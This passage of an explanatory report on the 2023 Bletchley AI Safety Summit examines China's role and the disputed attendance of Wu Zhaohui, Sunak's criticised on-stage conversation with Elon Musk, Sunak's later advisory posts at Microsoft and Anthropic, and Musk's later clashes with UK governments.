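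The Chinese Academy of Sciences had more than a nominal role, because its researcher Yi Zeng chaired a roundtable on the first day. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Zeng said every country should have something like an AI safety institute, and the institutes should form a network. Ten countries and the European Union began forming such a network at the Seoul summit six months later, without China.

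### Wu's speech

Wu shared the stage at the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters reported that he offered more dialogue on AI safety and said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. He also called for governments to share AI knowledge and make the technology available "on open source terms". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* adds that he wanted AI to remain under human control. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), in the state-owned China Daily, emphasised his call for the Global South to have more say.

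Much of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October. It supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing a new international institution within the United Nations. It also opposed technological barriers. Xi announced it a day after the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Drexel read Wu's remarks about equal rights as an allusion to those controls. He also noted that China benefited from the open release of models, a practice some people in the West were starting to question. According to the UK Government's notes, participants in that day's roundtables were more cautious about open models than Wu was. So Wu's offer of cooperation came with a request for easier access to the technology, which the United States and some other guests were reluctant to give.

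China's signature can also be read in different ways. Concordia AI saw the signature and China's active participation as evidence of an "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues". Concordia had reason to be hopeful, since it was a guest and promotes such engagement. Drexel thought Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, but might also be trying to gain time for their own developers. Either motive would have been enough for China to sign, because the declaration had no binding rules.

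China got some recognition in return. The UK Government's summary of the summit mentions Xi's initiative alongside other countries' projects and records that participants described their domestic frameworks, including China's.

### Where was Wu on 2 November?

Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but that the government would not invite them to the second, which was for like-minded countries. Dowden was vaguer, telling Bloomberg TV on 1 November that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions with like-minded countries. The next day Britain left China out of its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. The Guardian reported that the organisers had kept Chinese officials out of the sensitive talks. Sunak did not answer directly when a journalist asked why he had excluded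 China from the final day.

On 3 November the Chinese science ministry gave a different account. It told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting at the summit the day before, and referred questions about the arrangements to the British (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

ChinaTalk reproduces a photograph from the British government's Flickr account that shows Michelle Donelan in a bilateral meeting with Wu at Bletchley Park. The caption is dated 2 November. If that date is right, the wire report that China was not present that day was wrong.

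The two accounts are consistent if Wu attended Donelan's meeting with other ministers, which the UK Government's programme scheduled alongside Sunak's session. That meeting was the natural place for a science and technology official like Wu, and he could have attended it without joining Sunak's session or standing for its photograph. The Reuters headline put China in the "leaders'" meeting, but Wu's ministry said only that he attended a ministerial one.

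Two later accounts support this reading. Horsfall wrote in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials attended both days but that Britain did not invite them to one meeting on safety and security risks. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* states that the Seoul organisers followed Bletchley's invitation list, including by inviting China only to the ministerial meeting.

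Still, nobody has published a list of who attended Donelan's meeting, and the UK Government's notes on the second day's roundtables don't name the countries that took part. The photograph shows Wu on the site, but the only account of what he did there comes from his ministry. He may have seen Donelan alone, and his ministry may have described this as a ministerial meeting.

It is also unclear whether China refused to back the safety testing statement or never had the chance, but the second seems likelier. No public evidence shows that Britain asked, although Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed, which might suggest a refusal. The governments in the UK Government's statement planned to test models for dangers to national security, share some of the results and exchange staff. Britain is unlikely to have wanted to do that with a country whose suspected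 spying had dominated the news in September. Reuters also suggested that protocol kept Wu away, because he was junior to the others at Sunak's meeting. That might explain the photograph, but a more senior official could have endorsed the statement from Beijing.

Clifford's later description of the summit matches this arrangement. He told ChinaTalk that it had a global layer, which he always expected to be "thin", and a thicker one among Western countries. Garfinkel and Heim had proposed something similar, with side meetings to protect the frank discussions. China's part in the second day's agreements was limited. According to the UK Government's summary, all the countries present welcomed Yoshua Bengio's planned report on the science of AI risk, but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan.

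### How has the decision aged?

Later hosts kept inviting China. It took part in the Seoul summit of May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the declaration and the United States and Britain refused to sign. China's part in the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is harder to establish.

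Chinese institutions used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) includes Bletchley among the international forums that brought in prominent Chinese AI figures in the years before the association began. It also traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, so Bletchley deserves at most some of the credit. The invitation may have done more for Britain's relations with Beijing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI in May 2025, under a Labour government in London.

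By 2026 Bletchley no longer looked like the only chance to include China, though some people at Garfinkel and Heim's workshop had feared it would be. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN meeting in Geneva that July as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Meanwhile, the United States gathered 34 partner countries for a statement on AI and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues also cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 75% for the United States. That made China a distant second, but still much too large to leave out of global rules.

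In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) confirmed the agreement on an incident channel. It would be a stretch to credit Bletchley with this agreement, which came almost three years later, under a different American president and without Britain. But it makes Duncan Smith's objection look dated, because few people would say the Trump administration talked to China about AI out of weakness.

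Truss predicted that China would not keep its word, and that has never been properly tested. In the UK Government's text of the Declaration, China committed to very little beyond a general promise to cooperate. Sunak claimed at the end of the summit that China's signature had proved the doubters wrong, but Truss had not said that China would refuse to sign. China has kept talking, which requires little of it. It was not among the governments behind the testing plan, which was also voluntary but involved greater commitments.

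## Why did Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk draw criticism?

On the evening of 2 November 2023, after the summit ended, Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on a stage in London. Critics said that the prime minister had flattered a man whose companies his government regulated, drawn attention away from the summit's agreements and auditioned for his next job. Sunak and his defenders replied that Musk was too important in AI to ignore. Sunak later became a paid adviser to two AI companies, Microsoft and Anthropic. Neither is Musk's, and Sunak told officials he would give the money to charity.

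### What happened at Lancaster House

The talk took place at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. The Spectator Australia's *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023) wrongly puts it at Bletchley Park. *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* (Stacey, 2023) reports that Musk had been at Bletchley Park the day before, when reporters questioned him outside the summit.

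The Press Association, cited in LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023), reported that Musk's social network, X, streamed the talk later rather than live, though people often call it a livestream. A New Statesman reporter who was in the room wrote that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that television channels had to use its footage.

The Press Association reported that the conversation lasted 50 minutes, while Stacey and the Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* put it at 40. The recording supports the shorter figure. The version on Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a podcast page that mislabels the talk as a new interview and includes a machine-made transcript, lasts 41 minutes.

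The five questioners in that transcript appear to be business guests: Alice Bentinck of Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First; the head of a pharmacy chain; the entrepreneur Brent Hoberman; the founder of an AI company in Leeds; and someone from the software company Adobe. The New Statesman's reporter confirms that the press, in the back rows, could not ask anything, although a news report carried by Audible says that journalists asked questions.

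The two men also met privately beforehand, according to the magazine Skeptic, which published a partial transcript of the public talk. An official list of Sunak's meetings includes one that day with Tesla, SpaceX and X, on subjects including AI safety and regulation. The list appears in the *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job at Microsoft from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted the jobs that former ministers took. The entry doesn't mention xAI, Musk's AI company.

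### What did they talk about?

Sunak opened with Bill Gates's praise for Musk, then asked what governments should do about AI. Musk said regulation would be annoying, but that "having a referee is a good thing". He said a government that could see what companies were doing and warn the public would be "very powerful", even without firm rules or any means of enforcing them. Sunak replied, "hopefully we can do better than that".

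Musk also approved of Sunak's disputed invitation to China, saying of the Chinese, "if they're not participants, it's pointless". He slightly favoured open models because outsiders could at least see what was going on. But he weakened this argument by adding that a published model is still a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", which people can test but not simply read.

When Sunak asked about employment, Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and that everyone would have a "universal high income". Sunak answered that work gives people meaning. When asked what excited him about AI, Musk suggested friendship. He said a system that remembered every conversation could know someone better than they knew themselves, and might help one of his sons, who had trouble making friends. Sunak called this a "surprising answer".

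Late in the conversation, Hoberman asked whether a country could fall behind by having too few robots. Musk said that people can escape a car by running upstairs, but a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere". He wanted each robot to have a local off switch that nobody could change over the internet. Sunak said people in that day's session at Bletchley had made the same point about physical off switches. Sunak seemed to be telling Musk something new, which suggests Musk had not been in the session, although the government's statement on testing listed xAI as a participant.

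Sunak and Musk spent a good deal of time on subjects outside the summit's agenda. Sunak promoted Britain's capital gains tax rate, visas and treatment of stock options. He also asked why Musk had moved X away from human moderators towards Community Notes, where users add context to posts. Musk said it was working well. Sunak thanked him for a "very helpful" answer and turned to the audience.

### Was Sunak too deferential?

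The New Statesman's reporter called Sunak's conversation with Musk a "fawning, softball interview". Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture secretary, told Sky News that Sunak was "playing the Mini-Me to Elon Musk". Gill, who works at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, was much more favourable to the summit in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, but found the talk "oddly deferential" and thought it might seem to devalue the office of prime minister.

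Musk also had conflicts of interest. Any rules on frontier AI would apply to his company xAI, and a Newsio analysis (2023) pointed out that his other businesses could conflict with British foreign policy, for example through Starlink, his satellite internet service, in Ukraine and Gaza. The heads of other AI companies had conflicts of interest too, but Sunak did not give them 40 minutes alone with him on stage. Unions were not represented at the summit.

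Some critics objected before the event. Sunak had advertised it with a video in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the non-profit We and AI, said she had thought the video was a joke and that the government was handing the "seat of democracy" to a private firm, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at UCL, said that a government interested in serious policymaking "would have invited different people", though he credited it with starting to listen to civil society. The same article includes a Savanta poll in which 55% of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

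Sunak told the BBC that Musk had invested in AI, developed it and warned about its risks for more than a decade, which is a good reason to talk to him. Other leaders also met Musk in 2023, including Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni, Narendra Modi and Benjamin Netanyahu, according to Audible's report. An unnamed Labour shadow minister agreed that Britain had to engage with Musk, but told PoliticsHome that an on-stage interview to promote X and Sunak's career was "sycophantic and desperate".

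Officials also valued Musk's support for regulation because he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. But his support was inconsistent. The New Statesman noted that less than a month earlier Musk had complained of civilisation being "strangled to death one regulation at a time". On the day of the talk, he posted a cartoon of governments warning about AI while privately hoping to build it first.

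Clifford later defended the talk by saying it "was not a summit event". The separate venue and audience support him, and Gray's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* placed the talk within Sunak's "Business Connect" programme for company leaders. But Sunak used it to promote the summit's testing agreement, and Stacey reported that officials arranged it because they were so pleased to have attracted Musk to Bletchley. Most viewers would reasonably have taken the talk as the summit's closing event.

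Sunak was not entirely deferential. *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* (Forrest, 2023) emphasised their disagreement about the value of work, though "clashes" is a strong word for the exchange. Sunak asked where people would find drive and purpose without jobs, Musk joked about working at three in the morning for no reason, and Sunak joked back.

The critics are right about the format, if not about the decision to engage with Musk. Sunak could have sought the same endorsement in private and announced it afterwards, or at least let reporters ask questions. Instead, he gave Musk a friendly interviewer and audience, and control of the broadcast.

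Labour raised the matter in the House of Commons. Keir Starmer accused Sunak of "fanboying" on 15 November, according to The Independent's *Starmer accuses Sunak of ‘fanboying’ over Elon Musk in heated exchange*. A week later Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, asked what Sunak thought he might learn from an "unelected, super-rich individual" whose platform was losing advertisers. Sunak replied that Zeichner did not understand how much technology companies mattered to economic growth, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023). He said the world had seen Britain "playing a lead in defining the regulations", but did not mention Musk or say what he had learnt.

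### Did the talk overshadow the summit?

Andrew Rogoyski, an AI specialist at the University of Surrey, complained that talk of killer robots had drawn news coverage away from the summit's agreements. Clifford later joked about a similar point.

Sunak suggested that more people should give up a regular pay cheque to start a company, which Labour's Jonathan Ashworth called "out of touch" during a cost-of-living crisis. LBC's headline was about this suggestion. Forrest's and The Irish Times' headlines were about the end of work, and Seal's (2023), *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, was about regulation. Killer robots were not really the main problem, and none of the four main headlines mentioned robots.

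All four articles mention the Bletchley Declaration or the testing plan. LBC overstates the plan, describing it as an agreement by companies not to release models until they had been tested. The articles were reports of the talk, so they naturally put Musk first, and they can't show how much coverage the summit received elsewhere. Gill thought Sunak would be pleased with the coverage overall. He described prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, and thought the agreements were close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

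Still, Sunak took an avoidable risk, because Musk was likely to say something more quotable than the summit's chair's statement. Sunak had spent two days persuading governments to discuss biological weapons and loss of control over AI, then finished with an unscripted conversation about AI friends and the end of employment.

Other commentators mostly thought the talk was dull. Gray, in the Spectator, found it "essentially banal", the sort of conversation everyone had already had many times that year. He thought Musk's remarks about truth might have led to a more interesting discussion, but the business guests returned to regulation and finance. The New European called most of the talk "asinine", but gave Musk credit for his point about the limits of open models. On this view, Sunak did no great harm but wasted a chance to question one of the most powerful people in the industry.

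### Was Sunak looking for a job?

Labour's Peter Kyle suggested that Sunak was thinking about his next job. Before the talk, an attendee at the AI Fringe had already told PoliticsHome that Sunak was "lining himself up with the tech bros" for when he lost the election. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had made a similar move by becoming a senior executive at Meta. The New Statesman's reporter considered this theory but thought it more likely that Sunak wanted Musk to help rally right-wing voters on X, much as a newspaper owner might.

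Sunak left office in July 2024 and remained an MP. In October 2025 he announced part-time posts as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, both of which had attended the leaders' session at Bletchley. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists other appointments, including one at Goldman Sachs, the bank where he used to work, and a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Sunak told the committee that he would donate his pay from both AI companies to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded.

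ACOBA imposed much the same conditions on both AI posts. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not:

- lobby the British government for the company or use his government contacts to its advantage
- advise on bids or contracts involving the government
- initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister

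Those limits ended in July 2026, only nine months after he announced the jobs. A ban on using privileged information has no end date. *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) reported that he was still an adviser in June 2026 but was barred from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job there as a reward for his decisions in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company, and Sunak said Anthropic had contacted him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. ACOBA reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft, though it acknowledged that some of his policies might have benefited both companies indirectly.

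The committee relied heavily on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it, and its account of his contact with Anthropic is incomplete. According to the letter, he met the company once, at a roundtable in May 2023, and "may have come across" it at large events such as the summit. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is in the official photograph of the much smaller leaders' session. Amodei was there with other executives, so this doesn't suggest anything improper, but the contact was more than a chance encounter.

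Kyle's suggestion looks more plausible than it did in 2023, because Sunak did go to work for AI companies. But that doesn't show that he interviewed Musk to get those jobs. Musk was a poor choice of referee for a job at Microsoft, the largest investor in OpenAI, because Musk had left OpenAI after a dispute and was now competing with it. Sunak was also interested in the industry long before the interview, having studied at Stanford and invested in technology companies before he entered politics. He may have wanted to impress Silicon Valley in general, or he may just have enjoyed talking to Musk. The donations make money an unlikely motive for taking the posts, but he could still have wanted influence or status.

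Clifford has since joined Anthropic as well. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he resigned as chair of ARIA, a British government research funder, in September 2026 because of the conflict of interest. The two appointments give critics a fair reason to worry about how easily people move between government and AI companies, but they are not evidence of what either man intended at Bletchley.

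### How did Musk get on with later governments?

Within weeks of Labour's election victory, Musk blamed mass migration for riots in Britain and accused Starmer, the new prime minister, of unequal policing. In January 2025 Starmer condemned "lies and misinformation" after Musk attacked his record on child sexual exploitation, ABC News reported in *UK leader Starmer slams 'lies and misinformation' after attacks from Elon Musk*.

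The quarrel continued in June 2026, when Starmer said after riots in Southampton that Musk was "trying to whip up division" (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk accused of ‘interfering’ in British politics*, 2026). Later that month, Musk claimed that a plan to ban under-16s from social media would turn Britain into a "police state" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Condemns UK Social Media Restrictions as Government Surveillance Trick*, 2026). By December, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister and wanted Britain to lead on AI regulation (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

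Musk's AI products also ran into legal trouble in Britain. At Lancaster House, the guest from Adobe had asked about digitally signing images so that people could tell which were real, and Musk called it a good idea. In June 2026 the Labour MP Jess Asato said she was suing xAI, alleging that someone had used its chatbot, Grok, to make fake pictures of her in a bikini, according to AsiaOne's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an inquiry after reports that Grok had produced sexualised deepfakes of adults and children. In October Ofcom (2026) gave an update on that investigation and on X's handling of hate and terrorist content. It still had serious concerns about the content, although X was responding to reports faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

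Sunak could not have foreseen most of this, and much of the quarrel was about immigration and policing under a government run by a party Musk disliked. But X's problems were already publicly known in November 2023. Musk had dismissed many of its moderators, and the European Commission had warned him about false information on the platform. Sunak could have asked him about that in public, but instead asked him to explain why Community Notes worked better.
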